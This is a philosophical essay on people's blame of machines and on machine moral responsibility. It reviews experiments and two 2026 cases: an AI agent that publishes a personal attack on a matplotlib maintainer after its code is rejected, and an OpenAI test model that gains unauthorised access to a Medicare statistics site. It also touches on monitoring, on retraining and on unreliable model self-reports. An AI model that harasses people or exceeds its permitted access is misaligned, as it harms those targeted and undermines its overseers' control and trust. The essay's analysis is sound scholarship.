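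Afterwards the researchers interviewed each student for 50 minutes. They asked how accountable Robovie was, how accountable a person would be for doing the same thing, and how accountable a vending machine would be for failing to give change. Of the 40 students, 26 (65 per cent) held Robovie accountable to some degree. On average they held it less accountable than the person but more accountable than the vending machine.

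Throughout the experiment, a person in another room controlled Robovie's speech and movements. Kahn's team used this "Wizard of Oz" technique to give every student much the same conversation. The students were therefore arguing with a hidden person who was following a script, and the researchers had decided in advance that nobody would get the prize. The script may also have influenced the result, since Robovie kept telling students that it was responsible.

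Language models can now hold such a conversation without a hidden operator. Studies of how people blame machines have also used much larger samples, but most asked participants to judge written stories, so the participants lost no money themselves.

### Causing harm and deserving blame

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that made its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether heavy rain diluted it or a dry season left many people ill.

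Participants considered the action about equally wrong in all three cases, but generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company. Their judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, for the robot as much as for the others. Participants could have said that the robot only "knew" in inverted commas, but they were no more inclined to choose that description. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people weren't just speaking metaphorically. However, the story had explicitly said that Jarvis knew, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had read.

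The participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. People usually blame a human more when the outcome is bad. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of letting a responsible human escape blame once there are victims. That may be right, but they asked only how much Jarvis was to blame, so the results don't show whether participants shifted that blame to the farming company.

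People who call a machine responsible may mean something other than that it is to blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight notions of responsibility in two experiments about bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants judged that an AI system and a human doing the same task caused the outcome to a similar degree, and they blamed them to a similar degree. But they gave the human more responsibility of the kinds that concern present and future duties. So people may blame a program for a bad decision without thinking it has a duty to do its job properly, as Marta had when she agreed to feed the cat.

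A more recent study shows how causing harm and deserving blame can come apart. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people in Britain and the United States that an AI system had hacked into bank accounts. They varied how much of the plan came from its user, and asked participants to rate the AI and the user separately from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

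| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI only carried out an order, participants rated it much higher as a cause than as something to blame. Its blame rating was still 47 out of 100, which is more than most people would give a simple device that jammed. Once the AI chose the means itself, its blame rating rose almost to the level of its causal rating. Letting it choose the goal as well made little further difference.

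Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. They may have assumed that a person can refuse an order more easily than a machine can.

These ratings don't mean that people think of machines as equals. In a survey described by the Sentience Institute, 975 people rated 26 entities, including several AI systems. They rated a self-driving Tesla the most morally responsible of the AIs, and about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

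### Punishment and apology

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), by Lima, Meeyoung Cha, Chihyung Jeon and Kyung Sin Park, reports that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots for harm. Yet the same people doubted that punishment would achieve its aims, and they were unwilling to give machines the legal status that would make it possible. Whether the machine had a body made no significant difference.

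This apparent contradiction may come partly from what people mean by "punish". Lima's team suggests that people mainly want reform, which for a machine would mean reprogramming. If so, someone who says that Lena's delivery robot deserves punishment may mean only that somebody should fix it. Wanting it fixed is closer to what Strawson calls the objective attitude than to resentment.

Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, measured blame and punishment separately. A small robot told participants that it had once failed to divert a runaway train, so that four miners died instead of one. For half of the participants it added that it felt guilty and ashamed. In two online studies, with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, average ratings for both blame and punishment were low:

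| Study | Blame for the deaths (1–7) | Punishment for the deaths (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| American, online | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Dutch, online | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Blame was higher than punishment in both studies, so the paper's title is misleading if read to mean that people were more willing to punish the robot than to blame it. The title refers to a statistical result. How much people thought the robot could feel helped to predict punishment but not, in the main analysis, blame. A third study, with 106 people who met the robot in a laboratory, did not reproduce that pattern, and Lee and colleagues report that these people wanted neither to blame nor to punish the robot.

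People blamed Robovie in a laboratory but not the robot in the mining story. The most obvious difference is that Robovie had just deprived its participants of $20, whereas the miners were fictional. People judging a story may also be more forgiving, or less interested, than people who feel cheated. Strawson's account is about actual injuries, which is a reason to take the Robovie study seriously despite its small sample.

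None of these studies measures well whether people want a machine to apologise. Kahn's team came closest when they asked whether Robovie could be forgiven. Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that about three-quarters of the students thought it could, though only half considered it conscious and about 30 per cent thought it had emotions. One student's explanation suggests that the word "forgive" can be misleading. The student compared Robovie to a dog that gets mud on the furniture, and said it would be easy to forgive because it was "just" a robot. The student seems to have been exempting Robovie rather than forgiving it in Strawson's sense.

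People can like a machine's apology without believing that they are owed one. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a philosophical paper on social identity and blame for robot errors, cites a study in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake to robots that blamed the person or the team. It cites another in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to apologetic ones with male voices. Similarly, people stuck in a lift may prefer a recorded "sorry for the delay" to silence without thinking that the lift has wronged them.

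Participants in the bail experiments expected both human and artificial decision-makers to justify their decisions, which comes closer to answerability. But a defendant kept in jail by a program's decision could want the program's reasons so that a lawyer can challenge the court, without thinking that the program owes anyone an explanation.

### Does blaming the machine protect its maker?

If people blame machines, companies may be able to avoid blame themselves, a danger Schmitz and Bryson describe as an ethics sink. A company might even have an incentive to give its products faces and friendly voices. This would work only if human-like design led people to blame the machine more and the company less.

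The evidence that human-like design attracts blame is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that when their robot expressed emotion, people thought it more capable of both thinking and feeling, but didn't reliably blame it more. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Bertram Malle's group about another runaway vehicle. People blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several, but they blamed mechanical-looking robots more than the human. The Tesla that came top of the survey of 26 entities doesn't look human either. The bank-hacking results suggest that apparent independence may matter more than looking human.

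In a 2024 study by Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. But when Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story in their own experiments, participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, even though it was far removed from the hacking. This reduced the causal responsibility they gave the user, but not what they gave the AI. The developer might more easily escape notice when only the machine is present, as with Robovie.

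*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book about experiments with 5,904 people, reports that delegating work to AI tended to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. This also gives some reason to doubt that machines usually shield those in charge. If a manager replaces a clerk with software, people may hold the manager responsible because there is no longer a clerk to blame.

A company can also blur its responsibility with ordinary words, without making the machine seem human. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about manipulative behaviour by chatbots, such as excessive flattery. When a chatbot hid how it reached its answers, 13 participants held the language model itself responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some suspected that companies were trying to deflect blame by posting warnings that the system may be wrong. Yet people who thought the company was in control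 often felt that the warnings partly excused it.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of where the blame goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36 per cent gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

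If the AI had only been standing in for the company, its share of the blame should have gone to the company. Often some of it went to the user or the victim instead. The researchers call this "blame leakage", and found it in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. The range is wide partly because it isn't obvious what should count as leakage. Suppose a juror gives the AI 20 per cent of the fault, the company 40, and the user and the victim 20 each. If the juror then splits the AI's share in proportion, the company ends up with 50 per cent and the other two with 25 each, so the victim's share has grown, but only at the same rate as everyone else's.

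But even a small increase in the victim's share of the blame can be expensive. Under the strictest American rule on shared fault, a victim who is 1 per cent to blame gets nothing. Jurors who learned about such a rule rarely changed their findings because of it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover everything they are owed from any company or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help if a user who shared the blame had no money, but it would not restore what the victim lost because a juror wrongly blamed them.

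The mock jurors were assigning legal fault after some training in the concept, so their percentages may not reflect whom they resented. But the experiment shows that removing the machine from the list doesn't automatically return its blame to the maker. That makes Bryson's conclusion harder to apply, because if she told the jurors, correctly, that the AI is not a proper defendant, some of them would find more fault with a man who had believed he heard his wife's voice.

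Stedtler and Leventi predict that such misplaced blame will follow social expectations. If people expect women to be helpful, they may blame a woman who doesn't help a struggling robot and excuse a man who does the same. Like Manne, Stedtler and Leventi think reactive attitudes often enforce people's social roles, and they worry that habits learned with robots carry over to people. They agree that the maker often deserves the blame and recommend designing robots that resemble people less. They report no experiment of their own and call for research on the question, so their prediction is still a hypothesis.

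The worry about shielding is reasonable, but there is little evidence that a human-like appearance is enough to protect a company from blame. People can blame a machine, its user and its developer at once. The company seems most likely to benefit when nobody draws attention to its part in the decision.

### What the experiments imply for the peer argument

Such experiments can show that people direct something like reactive attitudes at machines, though a person can put a 5 on a blame scale without feeling anything. The ratings may still count, since R. Jay Wallace holds that it is enough to judge that resentment would be appropriate. The students who told Robovie that it had cheated give better evidence of the feeling itself.

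The experiments can't show that such attitudes are fitting. If a survey in Falaise in 1386 had found that most people blamed the sow, we would have learned a good deal about the townspeople's attitudes but very little about whether the sow deserved blame.

The results are the biggest problem for the descriptive reading of step 1. If it is enough that 26 of 40 students held Robovie responsible, then Robovie was a moral agent and Bryson's conclusion is false. If it isn't, someone has to specify how many people must blame a machine, and how strongly. On this reading, the robot on the potato farm would also be less of a moral agent in a dry year than in a wet one, since people blamed it less when its fertiliser made them ill.

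On the normative reading, people can be wrong about whether it is *proper* to hold a machine responsible. A realist would ask what abilities the machine has. The students probably thought that Robovie had counted their items and made its own decision, when an operator was making it repeat the number five. Shoemaker would ask instead whether Robovie merited the students' anger. Anger that depends on a mistake about who is speaking is poor evidence that Robovie merited it, and a student who learned about the operator could reasonably be angry at the researchers instead.

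Bryson can therefore accept all these findings and still say that blaming machines is a mistake. But she can't say that people *in fact* hold only their peers responsible, because they also do this to things they rate no higher than a chimpanzee. So step 2 also has to be a claim about proper blame, and it needs an argument that no survey can provide.

In the Robovie experiment, the robot seemed to understand complaints because it answered every one, but nothing in it understood any of them. The experiment shows that fluent replies can be enough to make people blame a machine, so their blame is not good evidence that the machine can understand them.

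## Two AI agents in 2026 and who answered for them

Robovie could argue with students only because a hidden person was speaking for it. By 2026, a language model with access to software tools could run its own account, write code and start a public quarrel with little help from the person who set it up. That year, two such systems did things that people had good reason to resent, and those people had to decide whom to complain to.

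### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing charts. Volunteers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. On 10 February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster one in a few places. The new function took 36 per cent less time in one benchmark and 24 per cent less in another, according to *PR #31132*, Longterm Wiki's copy of the proposal.

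The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own through a computer. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer writing up the problem than fixing it would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it.

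The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he had made similar changes himself, and published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. It posted a link under the closed proposal with the advice "Judge the code, not the coder" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Rathbun (2026) then listed the lessons of the episode in *Two Hours of War*, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

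Shambaugh replied directly to the agent, explaining why the project keeps some tasks for beginners and saying that a public attack was an inappropriate response to a closed proposal. He wrote that such an attack would normally earn an immediate ban, but that he would hold off and extend the agent "grace". Although he was reasoning with the agent, he said in the same reply that responsibility for an agent's conduct rests with whoever deployed it. The maintainers later locked the discussion, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*.

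The agent then published an apology, which Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves. The apology began, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer." The agent called its response personal and unfair, accepted that maintainers have good reasons for limiting contributions, and promised to read projects' policies in future.

At first, outsiders could not tell how much of this a human had directed. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* warned that the agent might be a person pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh later examined the account's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack about eight hours in. One person is unlikely to have done all that by hand, though someone could have stepped in for an hour. Shambaugh put the chance of a human impostor at 5 per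 cent, according to Slashdot.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to free software, so he told it to find projects, write code and submit it. His own messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want." He said he had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. A personality file described the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God," and included an instruction not to stand down. The file's "only real rule" was "Don't be an asshole." He wrote to Shambaugh, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." He left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

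He also stayed anonymous. In an interview published in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh told the actuary Jim Weiss that finding the operator would take one subpoena to GitHub, which hosts the code, and then another to Google. An apology made under a false name gives the injured party little, because nobody can ask the person who made it follow-up questions he would rather avoid. The operator had written the personality file, started the agent and ignored it for days, and he could fairly have answered for all of that, so there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The failure was in what Bryson calls accountability, a society's capacity to trace responsibility.

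### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained access without permission to non-public parts of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the model had seen personal health records.

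According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the access took place on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing its training after other OpenAI agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, by emailing a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach later that month.

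On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to come. "I want to begin with an apology," Kwon said. He told the committee that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI's response was "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the access without the company's email.

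Kwon said staff had wanted more facts before telling anyone, and had thought of the breach as a technical matter to take up with technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitored models in training as they worked, and would tell those affected at once, even before it understood what had happened. The week before, it had reported another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government had set up a task force, and was considering whether to make reporting such incidents compulsory and whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law.

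Nobody asked the model to explain itself, and no one seems to have found this strange. The committee knew whose model it was, and the company could apologise, change its procedures and suffer if Australians stopped trusting it. Bryson thinks people should respond this way. The case also shows that a responsibility gap may cover less than it first appears to. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen that a question about skin medicines would end inside a government system. But the company's weeks of silence afterwards were an ordinary human decision, and the committee could blame the company for that without any theory of machine responsibility.

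Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since other people may misuse such agents on purpose. It also meant that the company whose agent had just got in was asking the injured party to do some of the work.

### What the agent's apology lacked

The agent's apology is better worded than its operator's, because it states what was wrong with the article and isn't qualified by an "if". Yet most people would hesitate to say that the agent had apologized to Shambaugh, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

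The agent may not have understood what it was apologising for. It gave "review burden, community goals, and trust" as its reasons for accepting the project's limits. Shambaugh's reply had mentioned review burden, trust and the project's goal of bringing in new people, and had advised the agent to ask for clarification, which the apology also recommends. So the agent had picked out the main points of a rebuke and put them in its own words. People can do that without meaning any of it, but they also do it when they sincerely accept a criticism.

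Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, borrows a useful test from the philosopher Alison Hills. People who understand why something is wrong can follow an explanation, explain it themselves, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. The agent passed the first two parts of this test but had little chance to face a similar case. Shambaugh reports no second attack as it went on submitting code to other projects, but it had only a few more days in which to make one.

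This agent kept written records between sessions, so it avoids a common objection to machine promises, that a language model forgets a conversation as soon as it ends. That was a good objection to the chatbots of a few years ago. The agent's personality file included the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh" and "These files are your memory." It could read its own apology the next morning, much as a man with severe amnesia can keep a promise by looking in his notebook. But the operator rotated it between models from several companies, so the model that read the apology on Thursday may not have been the one that wrote it on Wednesday. Whether the agent that apologised still existed on Thursday depends on whether it was its files and account, which persisted, or the model, which may never have been used for it again.

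The agent also gave up very little by apologising, whereas people who apologise usually lose some face and accept that the other person now has a claim on them. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists four remedies that the public expects when a service fails: correcting the error, sanctioning whoever was responsible, compensating the victim, and making sure it doesn't happen again. The agent promised only the last. It didn't offer to take down the article, which would have been easy. This mattered because about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. But a person might have left the article up too, so the omission makes this a poor apology without showing that a machine couldn't make a better one.

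A promise to do better also means little if nothing has changed in whoever makes it. The personality file included an invitation for the agent to update it as it learned, but the version that The Decoder reprints still has an instruction not to let humans "bully or intimidate" the agent. That version also has instructions to read documentation and to ask if stuck, but nothing about projects' rules for contributors. The operator may have published an older version. If he didn't, the agent announced its new principles on a blog and went back to work under the old ones. People often fail to keep resolutions too, but they have to struggle with old habits, whereas the agent could have edited a sentence in the file.

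Forgiveness was also missing. Forgiving, in Strawson's sense, means giving up resentment, and Shambaugh had little or no resentment to give up. He told Weiss that the article hadn't bothered him personally, and that he had never been frightened because he knew there was no furious person behind it. He worried that readers would believe it and that the same thing would happen to others. His "grace" came before the apology and didn't depend on it. Although he courteously explained his reasons to the agent, this looks more like patience with a malfunction than forgiveness.

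Weiss asked Shambaugh whether someone could simply have told the agent to stop being a jerk. He doubted that it would then be the same agent, because with a new core personality "it's a completely different entity." If he is right, no machine can reform through a change to its character, because the change would replace the culprit with an innocent successor and leave nobody to forgive. That seems too strict, since people remain themselves through large changes of character, and we often forgive them because they have changed. But we usually care how the change came about, and a bully made gentle by brain surgery has not reformed in the way he would have by coming to see what he did.

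### Retraining, blame and upbringing

People can correct an agent like this by talking to it, editing its instructions, or retraining the underlying model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare. Shambaugh talked to it. His reply told the agent what it had done wrong and called for a response without assuming ill will, so it resembles the reproach that Brandenburg thinks we can properly address to a child. The reply seems to have worked, at least on what the agent wrote next. Editing and retraining can work whether or not anything in the agent understands what it did wrong.

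In a later comment, which Shambaugh quotes, the agent objected to the idea that its operator was responsible for it as a boss is for an employee. A boss can warn, retrain or dismiss people, it wrote, but what can an operator do "beyond adding a system prompt note?" This is a weak defence of the operator, who could have switched the agent off or rewritten its character at any time. Omar's manager can do neither to Omar. The objection is still partly right, because the operator was using other companies' models, so the natural way for him to correct the agent was to change its instructions. The companies could retrain the models but knew little about what the agent was doing, because he rotated between them so that none would see all of its activity. The power to correct the agent was therefore divided between the operator and the companies, and none of them used much of it.

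Retraining, like upbringing, can involve both giving reasons and shaping behaviour directly. Parents shape children long before the children can assess what is happening. Ines's father has been rewarding some of her habits and discouraging others since she was a baby. Engineers can train a model on explanations of why an act is wrong, as well as on examples of good and bad behaviour. In both cases, somebody with much greater power forms the character of a child or model that hasn't agreed to it.

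The more important difference is that retraining can remove a model's objections. If Ines thinks her father is being unfair, she can say so, badly at three and rather well at thirteen, and he may have to admit, as McGeer allows, that she is right. A company that retrains a model to stop attacking maintainers can also train away any tendency to say that maintainers sometimes make bad decisions. The model can't keep its complaint until it is better able to argue for it. The company also need never lose its power to shape the model, whereas parents normally lose theirs by the end of a child's upbringing.

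A company could bring retraining closer to upbringing by leaving the model able to object and treating its objections as possible evidence of the company's mistakes. The company would have to be sincere about this, since it could always retrain the objections away later. Whether it should do this is a separate question. Retraining has a large advantage over blame because a single correction can reach every copy of a model, while blame has to persuade wrongdoers one by one. After a breach of a health system, the public has good reason to prefer the method that works. Kwon's alarms and monitoring fit what Strawson called the objective attitude, since they manage the model, and nothing known about that model suggests that this wrongs it.

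### Whether understanding requires feeling

The doubt about whether the agent understood its apology reflects a more general doubt about whether anything without feelings could. Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms moral zombies, thinks nothing could. She argues that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. In her account, people are moved to act well by imagining the pleasure or pain their actions may cause. On this view, the agent's statement "I crossed a line" was empty because the agent has never felt pain.

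Semler argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the way a burn hurts. She accepts that it does require *access* consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, memory and the like. She then asks whether each of four abilities that moral agency requires has to involve feeling.

1. An agent must act intentionally, out of beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe it.
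2. It must possess moral concepts. This takes at least the ability to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones and to use moral ideas in new combinations.
3. It must respond to moral reasons, for example by helping a stranger because that is the right thing to do.
4. It must understand morality well enough to see how reasons bear on actions, which Hills's test is meant to capture.

Véliz's view is most attractive on the last of these. Semler replies that people often understand what they haven't felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters, and we know that making an octopus suffer is wrong even though we have no idea what its suffering is like. Véliz can answer that all these people have felt something, and that they need to have felt a little pain themselves to understand the rest. Semler admits that her examples don't rule this out, and that nothing yet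 exists that has moral understanding without consciousness. But she argues that the other side must explain what the memory of a single pain would add for a being that already knows pain is bad and can reason correctly from that.

Robert Harris's case gives her some support. He had suffered more than most people, yet this did not make him care about his victims' pain. Suffering is clearly not enough to make other people's pain matter to someone, though it could still be necessary. Véliz's better argument is about motivation. Semler replies that a being without feelings could still want other people to do well, and might even have fewer selfish wants than we do. This is coherent, but such a want would have to be a settled part of the agent. The matplotlib agent's wants, so far as it had any, came largely from a text file that its owner could edit.

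The dispute doesn't affect the verdict on that agent, because Semler doesn't claim that any present system qualifies as a moral agent, but it greatly affects what would count as progress. On Semler's view, researchers could test for moral agency by checking whether a system reasons well about new cases and acts accordingly. On Véliz's view, they would have to find out whether it feels anything, and there is no agreed way to do that. Semler concedes that some of our practices might be out of place with an agent that feels nothing, such as praise that aims to make it happy. The same reasoning would exclude blame that aims to make it feel guilty, and guilt is a large part of what many people want from an apology.

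### Mutual vulnerability

In "Find the Gap" (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant reject the usual explanation of the responsibility gap, that nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine does. Research on the mind suggests that people often have poor insight into their own behaviour and imperfect control over it, and we still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant are sympathetic to the forward-looking accounts of philosophers such as McGeer and Vargas, in which holding people responsible helps to make them better agents. They argue that the gap that remains is an asymmetry of vulnerability in the relationship between people and machines. AI systems aren't exposed to what people do to them in anything like the way people are exposed to what AI systems do.

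In the matplotlib quarrel, Shambaugh had a name, a career and a reputation that strangers could damage. He had already frozen his credit reports and removed his details from data brokers' lists, and he thought most future targets would be less prepared. He described the agent, by contrast, as "ephemeral" and "editable," and said it "can be endlessly duplicated."

The agent did have slightly more to lose than a chatbot that forgets everything. It had an account, a blog and saved notes, and if its aim was to get code accepted, a ban from matplotlib would have hindered it. Agents that work for months under one name may build up useful reputations, and maintainers could then influence what the agents do by threatening them. But the operator could have given the same files to a new account the next day. As long as that is easy, the operator has more to lose than the agent, and he had hidden his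 name.

OpenAI had much more at stake in Sydney, where it had customers, a public image and possible legal trouble. Even there the relationship was unequal, because for weeks the company knew something about an Australian government system that the government did not.

Mutual vulnerability explains much of why blame works between neighbours. Tom trusts Marta with his cat, she relies on him for her tomatoes, and each can be hurt by the other's bad opinion. Mutual vulnerability is less convincing as a condition of being *blameworthy*. A dying billionaire who ruins a stranger for amusement may have nothing to fear from her, but he is no less to blame. A defender could reply that he is still the kind of being her contempt could wound, or once was. But then the condition has become a capacity to care what others think, which is very close to susceptibility and doesn't require the vulnerability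 to be mutual. Vallor and Vierkant's asymmetry is better understood as a reason for people to be wary of relying on blame with machines than as a test of which beings deserve it.

### Designing agents that can answer

People may be able to hold machines partly responsible even if no machine is fully responsible. In "Artificial Moral Responsibility" (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that contemporary accounts of responsibility leave room for some ways of holding machines responsible, but not all. The three kinds of responsibility that Marta's neglect illustrates show how this might apply to the matplotlib agent.

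The attack was partly attributable to the agent, since it fits the opinionated character its files describe, though the operator did much to create that character. Accountability is the hardest to apply, because no sanction affected anything the agent clearly cared about. Answerability looks more promising, because anyone could ask the agent for its reasons, and it volunteered pages of them.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with why it acted. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, cites Lindsey's finding that current models have some ability to report on their own internal states, but a highly unreliable one. People invent reasons after the event too, as Vallor and Vierkant would point out, so unreliability can't be the whole problem. A false account also has different consequences for a person than for a model. If Marta tells Tom that she was ill and he finds a photograph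 of her on the beach, he has a second complaint against her, and she knows it. When a model gives a false account of itself, people mostly conclude that they should stop asking it.

Fenoglio thinks that even partial responsibility is too much to assign to a language model. He describes conversation with one as asymmetric, because the model produces sentences but only people judge whether they are correct and are accountable for what follows, and the sentences count for something only when people take them up. He argues that greater ability won't change this, because making a commitment means having a position in a shared practice, where others can challenge and sanction you and you lose something if they stop believing you. No test of a system's behaviour, on his account, could show that it has such a position.

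The Sydney hearing fits this description almost perfectly. The matplotlib case fits less well, because the agent challenged a human being. It accused Shambaugh of applying a double standard, and many readers agreed. Fenoglio can say that those readers made the accusation count, but every speaker depends on listeners for that. Celia's account of Newsom counted for nothing in court because the judge had it struck from the record. If standing is only what a community grants, then Celia had none, and Fenoglio's framework doesn't explain why withholding it wronged her while withholding it from a language model wrongs no one. The natural explanation is that she understood, suffered and had a life of her own to defend, but these are facts about her, and Fenoglio says that facts of this kind can't settle the matter. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such standing,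 but he would need a way to tell whether they should.

Shambaugh's reply to the agent raises the same question on a small scale. He told it that the project expected every contributor to follow its code of conduct, and he asked AI agents not to comment on the project's policy about AI. It would be insulting to tell human volunteers that they must obey the rules but may not discuss them. With agents it seems reasonable, partly because a single operator could send in a thousand of them to make the same case. But that reason depends on what agents are like now, and the project would need a different one if agents became few, lasting and independent of their operators.

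Cranefield and Oren ask, as engineers, what a software agent would need to give accounts of its conduct and demand accounts from others. They draw on public administration research for a sequence of reporting, questioning and judgement much like Bovens's model. They add that the process starts earlier, when the agent decides how to act, knowing that someone may ask, and what records to keep.

The matplotlib agent described its research, commands and reasoning in unusual detail in *Two Hours of War*, but it did so as a boast. Such records help only if someone with power over the agent reads them. This agent had no one to satisfy, so its account led to no judgement.

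At OpenAI there were such people, and a better-designed agent might have helped them. If the model had been built to recognise on 18 June that it had gone beyond its task, to stop, and to alert a named member of staff, Australia might have heard within days. That design doesn't require the model to be a moral agent. Cranefield and Oren use "accountable" to refer mainly to control, learning and trust, and they acknowledge that people use the word loosely, citing a review that found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles.

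They also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. Bryson's objection applies here, since an owner can build an agent that ignores penalties or edit it until it does. Only their demand for explanations survives the objection, because an explanation can be useful even when the agent giving it has nothing to lose. Shambaugh wants sanctions to apply to operators, through rules that identify AI agents, tie each one to an operator and make that operator liable. Had such rules been in force in February, he could have put his questions to an operator he could identify.

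The matplotlib agent's case separates susceptibility to blame from the other three conditions. The agent could understand a complaint and answer it, and it had enough power to do harm. It had no say in the project's rules, but giving it one wouldn't have made its promise any more reliable. It changed what it wrote within hours of being criticized, but nobody could tell whether anything lasting had changed in the agent. Susceptibility to blame therefore has to mean more than giving the right reply.
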